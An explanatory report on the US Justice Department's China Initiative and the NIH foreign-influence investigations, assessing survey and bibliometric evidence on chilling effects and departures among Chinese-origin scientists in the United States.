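# Chilling effects and departures of Chinese-origin scientists after the US Justice Department's China Initiative

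## The China Initiative and how its effects on scientists can be measured

The China Initiative was a US Department of Justice programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to combat Chinese economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state. Prosecutors used it against hackers, intelligence officers and companies. They also charged university scientists, most of them of Chinese descent, with hiding ties to China from the agencies that funded their research. Many scientists who had never been under investigation said they were afraid, and some left the country. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this the programme caused and whether it also reduced US scientific output. This is difficult because much else changed for these scientists in the same few years.

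### From stolen secrets to undisclosed ties

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, announced the Initiative on 1 November 2018. His launch speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (Sessions, 2018), dealt mostly with theft from companies and centred on an indictment over an alleged plot to steal memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an Idaho manufacturer. But Sessions added that Chinese espionage now reached research labs and universities. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals, including an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as university researchers whom China had co-opted into passing on technology.

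In the *William & Mary Law Review*, the legal scholar Rowe found that none of the professors charged under the China Initiative was accused of economic espionage. Their charges concerned disclosure. Applicants for federal grants have to declare their other funding and posts. Leaving out a salary from a Chinese university can amount to a false statement, or to wire fraud if the applicant got the grant money on the basis of the form. Prosecutors have to show that the omission was deliberate, but not that anyone passed on a secret. Lawyers and scientists call these research integrity cases. Many involved China's talent programmes, through which the state recruits experts from abroad by offering money and laboratories. Joining one is not in itself a crime, as the Trump administration acknowledged in a November 2020 report, according to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*. By then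 the Justice Department had won convictions in three cases involving academics.

In December 2021, Guo, Aloe and Hao, reporters at *MIT Technology Review*, counted 77 cases in the whole programme. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) counted people rather than cases. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, the preprint of a study published in PNAS in 2023, they put the number of academic scientists openly investigated at about 150, of whom some two dozen faced criminal charges. They also write that the Initiative mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's (2021) online list of example cases, where only about a quarter of the entries from December 2019 on concern researchers or institutes accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions. The department chose which cases to list, but the programme was clearly broader than its academic cases.

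The best known of those cases began on 14 January 2021, when federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The indictment alleged that Chen had failed to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese bodies. Within a week a faculty letter in Chen's defence had close to 200 signatures, The Wire China reported, and MIT paid the legal costs. Chen's laboratory still closed and the research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. Colleagues could see that a senior post at MIT gave no protection from arrest. In response, some of them founded the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that later ran the survey that Xie and colleagues rely on.

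### The NIH investigations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had begun a separate inquiry ten weeks before Sessions spoke. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, sent universities an open letter calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. The agency also contacted institutions about particular grantees. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cases disclosed by July 2021 covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases involved resources from China or activities there. Some scientists lost their grants and some lost their jobs, but criminal investigations were rare. *Pandora's Box* (2024), a research-news column in a psychiatry journal, reports that some of the institutions complained that they had felt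 pressure to act on shaky evidence of deliberate wrongdoing because they feared losing NIH funding.

The Justice Department's China Initiative and the NIH's programme are almost impossible to separate in the data, although the first put people on trial and the second cut off grants. They began within three months of each other and targeted much the same conduct, sometimes by the same people. The Justice Department's list of cases includes a rheumatology professor in Ohio who was sentenced to 37 months in prison for false statements and had to repay the NIH more than $3.4 million, and a $5.5 million settlement with the Van Andel Research Institute over Chinese grants missing from its NIH applications.

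A scientist who let a collaboration in Shanghai lapse in 2019 might not have been able to say whether the reason was the China Initiative or the NIH's inquiries. A study that compares the years before 2018 with the years after measures the combined effect of both. Comparing fields of research can partly separate them, because the NIH funds biomedicine but not, for example, combustion engineering. But prosecutors also charged biomedical researchers, and other funding agencies ran their own inquiries.

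### The threat, the charge of profiling and the end of the programme

The government could cite real cases of espionage and theft. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage. A former CIA officer received 19 years for conspiring to pass defence information to China. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, married scientists who worked in hospital research, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets about childhood diseases and sell them in China. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said there were more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology (quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also makes an argument about reciprocity, that open science rests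 on mutual trust and Chinese institutions work under a state that subordinates research to military and economic aims.

It is less clear how much of the threat came through universities, because Wray's figure does not separate professors from hackers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, examined publicly known cases of Chinese espionage since 2000 and found that 46% of those it could classify involved cyber espionage, which stricter grant forms would have done little to stop.

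Critics accused the department of ethnic profiling, saying it scrutinised people more closely because of their ancestry and treated ordinary omissions as signs of disloyalty. The best statistical evidence for this comes from before the Initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, involving 187 defendants, and inferred ethnicity from names. Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. Some causes of the disparity may be benign, according to the study, and its data cannot show what prosecutors did after 2018. The Initiative also led to convictions of people with no Chinese ancestry, most prominently Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had concealed his participation in China's Thousand Talents programme.

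Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review of several months. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said he believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven the Justice Department's actions, and he did not concede bias. He called the Chinese government a threat that "stands apart". But he faulted the grouping of cases under one country's name, which he said had helped create "a harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He had also heard from academics that the grant prosecutions could produce "a chilling atmosphere".

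Olsen's division would now supervise academic cases and weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of the omission and its link to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be more likely to avoid prosecution. The NIH did not make a similar statement until August 2024, when its director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged a "difficult climate" for Asian colleagues but denied that the agency had discriminated.

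### Attempts to bring it back

The House Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* lists re-establishing the Initiative among its measures against China. The committee advanced that package by 34 votes to 28 in September 2025 (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). More than 1,000 academics and over 80 organisations signed a letter against the provision, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). Lawmakers removed the provision. The final package passed the House by 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

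The effort to restore the programme by name failed there. In May 2026 the committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its bill for the following year, which funds "efforts to counter Communist China", in the words of the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. That wording could cover a revived Initiative but does not require one. A separate Republican bill of July 2026 would treat every company based in China as an instrument of the Chinese state in espionage cases, according to IANS's *US bill targets Chinese firms in espionage cases* (2026).

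Enforcement may be rising. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June 2026 that the country was "in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports his account of a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of them without an indictment so far. Fisher was speaking largely from his experience in a law practice, which is weak evidence of a national trend. If he is right, though, the years since 2022 cannot cleanly show whether scientists' fear fades once enforcement eases.

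### What would count as a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or suspicion. For example, a professor might drop an open, declared project in Wuhan. Giving up a secret second salary there after reading about the first arrests is instead deterrence, which the department wanted. The two can look identical in a publication record.

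A chilling effect matters to American science only if it reaches far beyond the people under investigation. Jia and colleagues study 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China. Even if all 214 of the NIH's known cases fell within that group, they would make up 0.6% of it, so any sizeable change across the group would have to come almost entirely from scientists outside those cases.

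Evidence of a chilling effect can come from scientists' stated fears, their departures or changes in their work. Asking scientists what they fear is the only direct way to learn their motives. But the existing surveys use convenience samples, made up of people the organisers could reach who agreed to answer, and the most frightened scientists may be the most eager to reply. Respondents can also easily say they have thought of leaving without intending to go.

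Departures are stronger evidence because leaving is difficult, but they come without a stated reason. Researchers usually infer them from bibliometric data (publication records that include authors, addresses and citations). They count a scientist as having moved if the scientist's papers list an American address and later only a Chinese one. The move may reflect push factors (conditions in the United States that drive people out) or pull factors (conditions abroad that attract them).

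Most scientists stayed, and a chilling effect on them would appear in their work as fewer grant applications, different collaborators, or fewer or less-cited papers. How to interpret these changes depends on which scientists a study follows. Jia and colleagues define their group by past collaboration with China, and a surname-based method classes only 28.5% of its members as Asian, so a loss in that group can't be read as a loss among scientists of Chinese descent.

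### Comparing changes

The usual method for measuring changes in scientists' work is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed (treated) group with the change in a similar unexposed (control) group. In a hypothetical study, the treated group could be American biologists who used to work with colleagues in China, and the control group those who used to work with colleagues in Germany.

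| Papers per scientist per year (invented) | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with China (treated group) | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Worked with Germany (control group) | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The method subtracts the comparison group's change from the China group's change: (8 − 10) − (6 − 7) = −1, or one paper lost per scientist per year. If we looked only at the China group, we would attribute two lost papers to the investigations, and if we compared the groups only in the years after 2018, we would conclude that the China group was doing better, with 8 papers against 6.

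That answer is right only if the China group would also have lost exactly one paper without the investigations. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two groups moved in parallel before 2018. This check helps, but it can't rule out later shocks that affected the groups differently. If Chinese laboratories stayed shut longer than German ones during the pandemic, and this reduced the China group's output by 0.6 papers, the investigations would account for a loss of only 0.4. The method can also understate the harm if the biologists with German partners grew wary of foreign ties too.

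China's growing appeal to scientists is the oldest rival explanation for the departures. Xie and colleagues point to its fast-growing research budgets, prestige, good pay and capable researchers, and the number of returning scientists they counted was rising well before the Initiative. A study of the Initiative's effect therefore has to look for an increase in departures beyond the existing trend.

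The effects of American hostility to China are harder to separate from those of the Initiative. This hostility grew from the 2016 presidential campaign onwards, and by the time Sessions announced the Initiative, the administration had already completed a trade investigation of China and published a White House report on its "economic aggression". A scientist of Chinese descent could feel unwelcome without having heard of the Initiative. A control group does not solve this problem, because the hostility mainly affected the same people as the investigations.

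The pandemic could make the Initiative look more or less damaging than it was. It interrupted joint laboratory work and brought a wave of anti-Asian abuse, and the effects of both could be mistaken for effects of the Initiative. It also kept people from leaving, which could hide some of the Initiative's effect. One respondent told Xie and colleagues that the family would have left the United States for good had the pandemic not cut off travel. Looking only at the period before the pandemic partly solves this problem, but less than fifteen months separate Sessions's speech from the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020. Research often takes a year or more to reach print, so few of the papers from that period can reflect a decision to change course.

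## What scientists said in surveys

Nearly all the published figures on fear among scientists of Chinese descent come from three surveys conducted between May 2021 and March 2022. Organisations of Chinese American or Asian American scholars and public figures ran or sponsored all three. The results leave little doubt that many of these scientists were afraid, but they are much weaker evidence of how many were afraid and how much of the fear came from the China Initiative.

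### A survey with a comparison group

Only one of the three surveys also questioned scientists of other backgrounds. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona ran it from May to July 2021 with the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans. According to *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021), they gathered the names of 75,762 faculty members, postdocs and graduate students in science and engineering at 83 leading universities. They emailed all 14,247 people with Chinese surnames and an equal number drawn at random from the rest.

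The survey received 1,949 valid responses, a response rate of 6.8%. It used surnames only to choose whom to invite, and respondents stated their own ethnicity. Of those who responded, 658 said they were Chinese, 782 said they were not, and 509 did not say. *US–China Geopolitical Tensions* (Li and Lee, 2022) reports a Chinese share of 46%, excluding the 509 who did not say.

| Share of respondents in Lee and Li | Chinese descent | All others | Other Asians only |
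|---|---|---|---|
| Feel racially profiled by the US government | 42.2% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Feel considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 50.7% | 11.7% | 25.6% |
| Have difficulty getting US research funding because of race, nationality or origin | 38.4% | 14.2% | 26.3% |
| Limited communication with collaborators in China* | 40.6% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Ended or suspended a collaboration with China early* | 19.5% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

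*The survey asked this only of respondents who had worked with China in the previous three years. The "other Asians" figures in these two rows represent five people each.

US citizenship gave only partial reassurance. Among scientists of Chinese descent, 40.0% of citizens feared surveillance, against 55.9% of non-citizens.

The answers about funding are harder to connect to the Initiative, because Asian applicants had reason to complain long before it began. From 1999 to 2019, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, approved proposals from white applicants at 1.4 times the rate for Asian applicants, according to Hewitt's *NSF awards funding to white scientists at higher rates than other groups*.

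The collaborations that ended early are more informative, though the numbers are small. Among scientists who had worked with China, 19.5% of those of Chinese descent had ended a collaboration early, compared with 11.9% of the others. That gap isn't significant at the strict 1% level that Lee and Li used. But 51 of the 65 scientists of Chinese descent who had ended a collaboration said they wanted to distance themselves from partners in China because of the Initiative, compared with 9 of the 33 others. They make up about 15% and 3% of the scientists in each group who had worked with China. Without them, the rates would be roughly 4% for scientists of Chinese descent and 9% for the others, so by the scientists' own account the Initiative explains the whole gap.

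Some respondents may have played down what they had done. Several of Lee's Chinese colleagues told her they had answered only because they knew her, and would otherwise have feared the survey was an FBI trap. One respondent admitted changing their answers about work with China.

### The Michigan survey

In July 2021 the University of Michigan Association of Chinese Professors polled its 370 members. Of the 123 who replied, 64% said they felt unsafe and 33% said the climate had made them consider not applying for US grants (Science, 2021). Nearly 20% said they had been investigated over research ties with China, most often by university officers. Either such investigations were unusually common at Michigan, or the members with the most reason to worry were the most likely to reply.

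The organisers later extended the survey to faculty associations at four more universities, and the figures were slightly lower. Of 295 respondents, 59% felt unsafe and 28% had considered avoiding federal grants, according to Xie and colleagues.

### The Asian American Scholar Forum survey

The largest sample of faculty comes from a survey by the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF), the advocacy group that scientists founded after Gang Chen's arrest. From December 2021 to March 2022, it asked its 55 members and the presidents of 11 Chinese American professional associations to share a link to an online questionnaire. Xie and colleagues removed students, people outside universities and people who did not identify as Chinese, which left 1,304 respondents. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

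The Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF) report and the 2023 PNAS paper, both titled *Caught in the Crossfire*, present these same survey answers, so they count as one piece of evidence. AASF's *New Report Showcases Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2022) announced the report in September 2022. The report and the paper have the same authors, two of whom, Yu Xie and Xihong Lin, chair AASF's data and research committee, according to AASF's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). The paper's data note, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2023), *Data for "Caught in the crossfire"*, confirms that the paper uses the AASF survey.

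Among respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had ever held a federal grant wished to avoid applying for more. Still, 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

Two of these figures sound stronger than the answers behind them. The 72% combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. The grant question asked whether people had "considered avoiding" applications because of the political climate. Xie and colleagues described this as a wish to avoid them, and Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* later said the atmosphere had "stopped Chinese scientists from applying". In the whole sample, including people who had never held a grant, 34% had considered avoiding applications.

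Respondents' reasons closely matched the prosecutions. Of those who considered avoiding grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that working with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion. Giving up federal money for fear of making an honest mistake on a form is a clear example of a chilling effect rather than deterrence.

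In regressions by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were the most fearful. Their odds of being afraid to do research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists. Their odds of considering avoiding grants were about 1.6 times as high, but that difference disappeared after controlling for fear. Life scientists were also more fearful than mathematicians and physical scientists, but at the same level of fear they were less likely to consider giving up grants, probably because they needed the funding. Almost all the respondents who meant to keep applying said they relied on grants for their research, life scientists especially.

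Full professors were more likely than assistant professors to consider avoiding grants, but less likely to consider leaving the country. People who had held federal grants were more likely to consider leaving.

### How much the samples exaggerate

Xie and colleagues warn that their figures probably overstate the harm. Scientists who felt the Initiative had affected them were more likely to take part, and because the survey's purpose was obvious, some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

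The first problem could matter a good deal. If frightened scientists were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51% who said they felt unsafe would correspond to about 34% of the whole group. That would still be a lot, but there is no way to tell from the survey whether the true ratio is two to one.

The AASF sample is also older and has a larger share of engineers than the population it represents. Engineering and computer science account for 35% of the sample, compared with 18% of foreign-born Chinese scientists with doctorates at US universities in census data. People aged 40 or younger make up 30% of the sample and 63% of the census group. Since engineers and senior professors were the most inclined to avoid grants, this mix probably raises the 45% figure for avoiding grants. It may lower the 61% figure for thinking about leaving, because junior faculty thought about it more.

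Xie and colleagues point out in their defence that the three surveys gave similar results, but a shared bias would also produce agreement. All three relied on people choosing to answer a survey about a threat to people like themselves. The AASF and Michigan questionnaires also used some nearly identical questions. The results agree only loosely where the questions are closest. About 47% of AASF's respondents had thought of moving to Asia, compared with 32% in the extended Michigan survey, which had a known response rate (also 32%).

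Xie and colleagues class all three surveys as convenience samples, which is slightly unfair to Lee and Li, who worked from a list of names. The weakness of their survey is that more than nine in ten people on the list did not answer. Their comparison group helps if worried people of every origin were more likely to reply, because the bias would then inflate both groups' figures and the gap between them would be more reliable than either figure. It does not help if worry mainly prompted scientists of Chinese descent to reply.

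The American Physical Society surveyed its members in 2021. *APS Surveys Impacts of Security Policies, Suggests Reforms* (Ambrose 2022) reports that 16% of 1,445 non-student respondents working in the United States had chosen to withdraw from international collaborations because of research security policies. Another 9% said they had been "directed to withdraw". The society had called for an overhaul of the China Initiative, so it wasn't neutral, but it surveyed physicists in general and asked about all foreign partners. The results suggest that caution had spread well beyond scientists of Chinese descent.

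### What the scientists were afraid of

The surveys took place during the pandemic, when anti-Asian abuse was widespread. In the AASF survey, 67% cited US investigations of Chinese-origin researchers as a reason for not feeling safe, and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

In regressions that adjusted for fear and other factors, respondents who had often been insulted outside work in the past year had about three times the odds of considering leaving the country as those who never had. Insults did not predict avoiding grant applications, but respondents who were afraid to conduct research had about four times the odds of avoiding them as those who were not. Thoughts of leaving therefore seem to reflect general American hostility as well as the investigations, while reluctance to apply for grants seems more specific to the investigations. These are correlations between answers the same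 people gave in the same survey, and anxious people may report more problems of every kind.

The Arizona survey results show a similar pattern. Among Asian scientists not of Chinese descent, 25.6% feared surveillance, about half the rate among scientists of Chinese descent but far above the 8.8% among non-Asian scientists. Anti-Asian hostility could explain much of the difference from non-Asian scientists. But these other Asian scientists were hardly more likely than non-Asian scientists to limit contact with partners in China, though only 38 of them had recently worked with China.

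Some scientists who dropped a project may have been following their university's advice, which the Initiative and the NIH investigations had helped to shape. In the AASF survey, 80% of those who answered said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3.4% said it still did. Lee and Li found that limiting contact with China correlated more strongly with believing that one's university discouraged it (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with fear of surveillance (0.22). The surveys also can't separate the effects of the Initiative from those of the NIH investigations, because a fear of "US government investigations" covers both, and several of Lee and Li's respondents named the NIH in their comments.

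### From considering to acting

Academics often think about moving, and the AASF survey had no comparison group or earlier wave, so it cannot show how far above normal 61% is. Xie and colleagues themselves write that the number who have returned to China is very small relative to the whole population. Lee and Li asked a narrower question that is easier to interpret, though it too concerns plans rather than actual departures. Among non-citizens, 42.1% of the Chinese scientists said that FBI investigations or the Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7.1% of the others.

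Data on scientists' actual behaviour are available at least for grant applications. Xie and colleagues note that applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF) fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, and by 28% among Asian American scientists. Although most of that period preceded the Initiative, nearly two-thirds of the overall decline came after 2018. The NSF's *Merit Review Digest* (2021) lists 51,562 proposals for 2011, 48,321 for 2018, 41,024 for 2019 and 42,723 for 2020.

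More and more National Science Foundation departments had stopped setting deadlines for proposals, which the agency's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) cites as a substantial reason for the drop since 2018. The timing of the drop also fits a chilling effect.

The 28% figure is also hard to interpret, because an Asian American scientist who stops stating a race looks the same in the data as one who stops applying. Gowder, writing for the research policy organisation SSTI, reports that the share of applicants whose race the NSF did not know rose from about 4% to about 20%.

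The reported 28% fall is poor evidence that Asian American scientists pulled back more than their colleagues. If they had cut their applications by the same 17% as everyone else and left the question blank equally often, their recorded applications would have fallen by 31%, assuming the whole rise in blanks came between 2011 and 2020 (1 − 0.83 × 0.80 ÷ 0.96), or by 25%, assuming only half of it did. The Asian American category also includes many scientists with no Chinese ancestry. People who fear profiling may be the most likely to leave the question blank, which would be a different kind of chilling effect, but these totals can't show whether they are.

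### Whether the fear has eased

There is no good data on how scientists' attitudes changed after the Initiative ended. Each of the three surveys covers a single period, and AASF does not appear to have repeated its survey and published the results. The AASF survey was still open when Olsen announced the end of the Initiative in February 2022, but Xie and colleagues do not compare answers from before and after the announcement. Junming Huang, a co-author of the paper, told Physics World that attitudes had taken a year to change after the Initiative's launch and would take longer to change after its end.

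More recent evidence is indirect. In November 2025, the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF, 2025) highlighted an open letter signed by more than 750 academics about the SAFE Research Act, a proposed ban on funding researchers with certain foreign affiliations. AASF warned that the bill did not clearly define "affiliation" and cited the Initiative's chilling effect. The signatures show that the worry persists among active scientists, though those who are badly frightened might not sign.

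Any new survey would also pick up many concerns unrelated to the Initiative. In a poll reported in *AAPI survey finds fading faith in US as destination for immigrants* (Quaggin, 2026), only a third of Asian American and Pacific Islander adults still saw the United States as a great place for immigrants. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists of all origins soon after the upheaval in federal science funding began in early 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. If scientists of Chinese descent now say they are thinking of leaving, only a comparison group like Lee and Li's could show how much of that is particular to them.

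## How many scientists left

The 2023 PNAS paper that reported the AASF survey also has the best-known count of actual departures. By that count, 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021, and the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the paper by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, says departures rose 75% after the China Initiative began. The Initiative's effect appears much smaller in the underlying numbers than that figure implies.

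### How the count works

The data come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers. According to their data note, Huang and colleagues searched authors' names for 832 common Chinese surnames and kept the people whose first paper gave a US address. They counted scientists as having left if they stopped giving US addresses and published from another country. They dated each move to the first paper after the last one with a US address.

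The method dates a departure by the first paper published from the new location. If a chemist publishes from Ohio until 2018 and next publishes from Nanjing in 2020, it dates the departure to 2020, even if the chemist moved in 2018. Given the usual publication delays, many departures dated 2019 must reflect decisions made before the Initiative began.

A doctoral student who publishes one paper in Texas and takes a first job in Shanghai also counts the same as a full professor who closes a laboratory. The count excludes a professor who first published in China and then spent twenty years at an American university. It also misses women who took a husband's surname, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and people who moved abroad and stopped publishing. But it probably includes some people with no Chinese ancestry, because surnames such as Chang and Han are Korean as well as Chinese.

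These errors matter less for the trend if they stayed about the same from year to year, but one of them probably didn't. A scientist who had already moved to China but still listed an American post would count as leaving only when they dropped the American address. Xie and colleagues cite a sharp fall in joint US–Chinese affiliations by 2021. Some recorded departures may therefore be scientists who had moved years earlier and stopped listing an American post once such ties became risky, which could be a chilling effect but isn't a departure.

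According to Stanford SCCEI, 48% of the scientists who left in 2010 moved to China, including Hong Kong, compared with 67% in 2021. Annual moves there therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760, while moves to all other countries nearly doubled, from about 470 to about 860.

### What the 75% compares

The supplement to the published paper describes an "accelerated departure rate (75% higher) in the last three years", as quoted by Chemistry World. The quotation does not include the baseline for the 75% figure.

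If the 75% increase compares departures in 2021 with those in 2018, it doesn't match the published total, assuming steady growth before and after 2018. The 2018 figure would be about 1,500 (2,621 ÷ 1.75), and departures would have grown by about 6.6% a year from 2010 to 2018. The twelve years would then total about 17,200 departures, nearly 2,800 short of the published total. This reading would also imply a large effect, because at the earlier growth rate there would have been about 1,800 departures in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than the reported 2,621.

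The total fits much better if 75% describes how much steeper the yearly increase in departures became. Departures would then have risen by about 130 a year up to 2018, reaching about 1,940 that year, and by about 227 a year afterwards. This gives a total of 19,957, almost exactly the published figure. About 290 of the departures in 2021 would lie above the old straight line. But if we expect departures to keep growing by about 10% a year, as they had before, instead of by 130 a year, almost none of them would be extra.

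The phrase could also mean that average departures in 2019–2021 were 75% above the average for 2010–2018. This reading also fits the total, and it doesn't require growth to have sped up. If departures had grown at a constant 10.2% a year, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, the average for the last three years would be 74% above the average for the previous nine.

### Whether departures sped up after 2018

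The growth rates below are calculated from the yearly figures for moves from the United States to China in the 2022 preprint by Xie and colleagues. These figures are somewhat lower than the published ones, probably because the published count includes Hong Kong.

| Moves to China | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth per year, 2010–18 | Growth per year, 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
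| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences and others | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

In percentage terms, moves to China grew slightly more slowly after 2018 than before. If the earlier growth rate had continued, there would have been about 1,580 moves in 2021, 90 more than Xie and colleagues counted. In absolute terms, however, the yearly increase rose from about 87 moves to about 143. If it had stayed at about 87, there would have been about 170 fewer moves in 2021.

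Percentage growth seems the better baseline, because both the number of Chinese scientists training in the United States and China's research budgets were growing. Still, growth of 14% a year can't last forever. It stayed at 12% even through a pandemic that closed borders, which might be a sign that something was pushing people out.

The differences in departures between fields don't match the investigations very well. Growth in departures fell by more than half in the life sciences, where we would expect departures to speed up most if the NIH investigations had driven many scientists out. Senior life scientists may be an exception, since Xie and colleagues found that moves by those with more than 25 papers picked up after 2019, while moves by junior life scientists slowed. Departures sped up a little among engineers and computer scientists, the most fearful group in the AASF survey.

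The count has no control group. Running the same search on Indian surnames, for example, could have shown whether foreign scientists in general were leaving more often. The count also doesn't adjust for the number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States. Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned 16,120 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2008–2011 and 22,866 in 2016–2019, according to FASEB (2023), a federation of biology societies. That 42% rise is too small to explain a near-tripling of departures, but it means the chance of any one scientist leaving rose less than the number of departures did.

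The pandemic makes the figures for 2020 and 2021 especially hard to interpret. Moves to China barely increased in 2020, then jumped from 1,215 to 1,490 in 2021, so nearly two-thirds of the increase since 2018 came in that year. Some of these people had probably postponed a move, while others may never have planned one. In February 2020 the United States barred entry to foreigners who had been in China during the previous two weeks (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*), which may have turned some visits home into long stays.

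The method may also inflate the counts for the final years, though this is an inference from how it works, and Xie and colleagues did not test it. The database stops in December 2021, so a scientist who left the US, published from Beijing in 2021 and published from Boston in 2023 is counted as having left permanently. Someone who made the same moves a decade earlier had time to reappear with a US address. If one in ten of the apparent leavers of 2021 later came back, about 260 would drop out of the count, almost as many as the 290 departures above the straight-line trend.

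### Students and new graduates

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), which has a control group, finds clearer signs of a change, though among younger people. It uses CVs that academics posted on ORCID, an online registry of researchers. It identifies ethnically Chinese people by running names through classification software, then compares them with everyone else before and after 2016, which it treats as the start of the rise in US–China tensions.

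Flynn and colleagues' main sample contains 129,223 people worldwide who began doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter a US programme, relative to other students starting doctorates. They describe this as a 15% decline, measured against the 24% of all students in the sample who enrolled in the United States. The drop was 5.7 points among ethnically Chinese students whose previous degree came from a university in the top tenth of a research ranking.

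China's growing appeal doesn't seem to explain the decline. Ethnically Chinese students became 2.2 percentage points more likely to enrol in another English-speaking country, but no more likely to enrol in China. There was also a weaker decline, of 2.3 percentage points, among those who had never studied in China.

Flynn and colleagues also followed 50,890 graduates of American universities into their first jobs. Ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take a job in the United States, or 4% of the overall rate of 85%. Since only about 15% of graduates in the sample took a first job abroad, this decline amounts to about a quarter more leaving. Moves to other English-speaking countries account for less than one point of the decline. Many of the other graduates who left probably went to China.

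The data stop in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain these results, but the results don't isolate the Initiative's effect either. By 2018, ethnically Chinese students were already five percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States than in 2015, relative to other students, and most of that year's students would have started before Sessions announced the Initiative in November. The decline therefore began before the Initiative's prosecutions, though these may have deepened it. The sample also leans towards successful researchers, since ORCID users tend to have more publications and grants than non-users.

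The decline was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, where enrolment fell by 3.5 points among ethnically Chinese students relative to others. There was no significant change in Democratic-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues also asked universities for their records of doctoral applications, but only two supplied the necessary data. Applications from Chinese nationals fell by about 32% relative to other applications after 2016 at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state.

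Students apply before any admissions office or visa officer makes a decision, so the drop in applications reflects the students' own choices. But two universities could differ for many other reasons. If the gap between states is real, it counts against the Initiative as the cause, because federal prosecutors and the NIH operated in every state. Local politics and general hostility fit the pattern better.

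### How many usually leave

Scientists have long left the United States. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with later publications. Among people of all nationalities who earned American science and engineering doctorates and kept publishing, about 10% had left within five years and 25% within fifteen. These rates have been stable for decades, and China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s.

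That stability doesn't rule out a rise among Chinese graduates. Students from China earned about 17% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020, so if their leaving rate rose by five percentage points, the overall rate would increase by less than one point.

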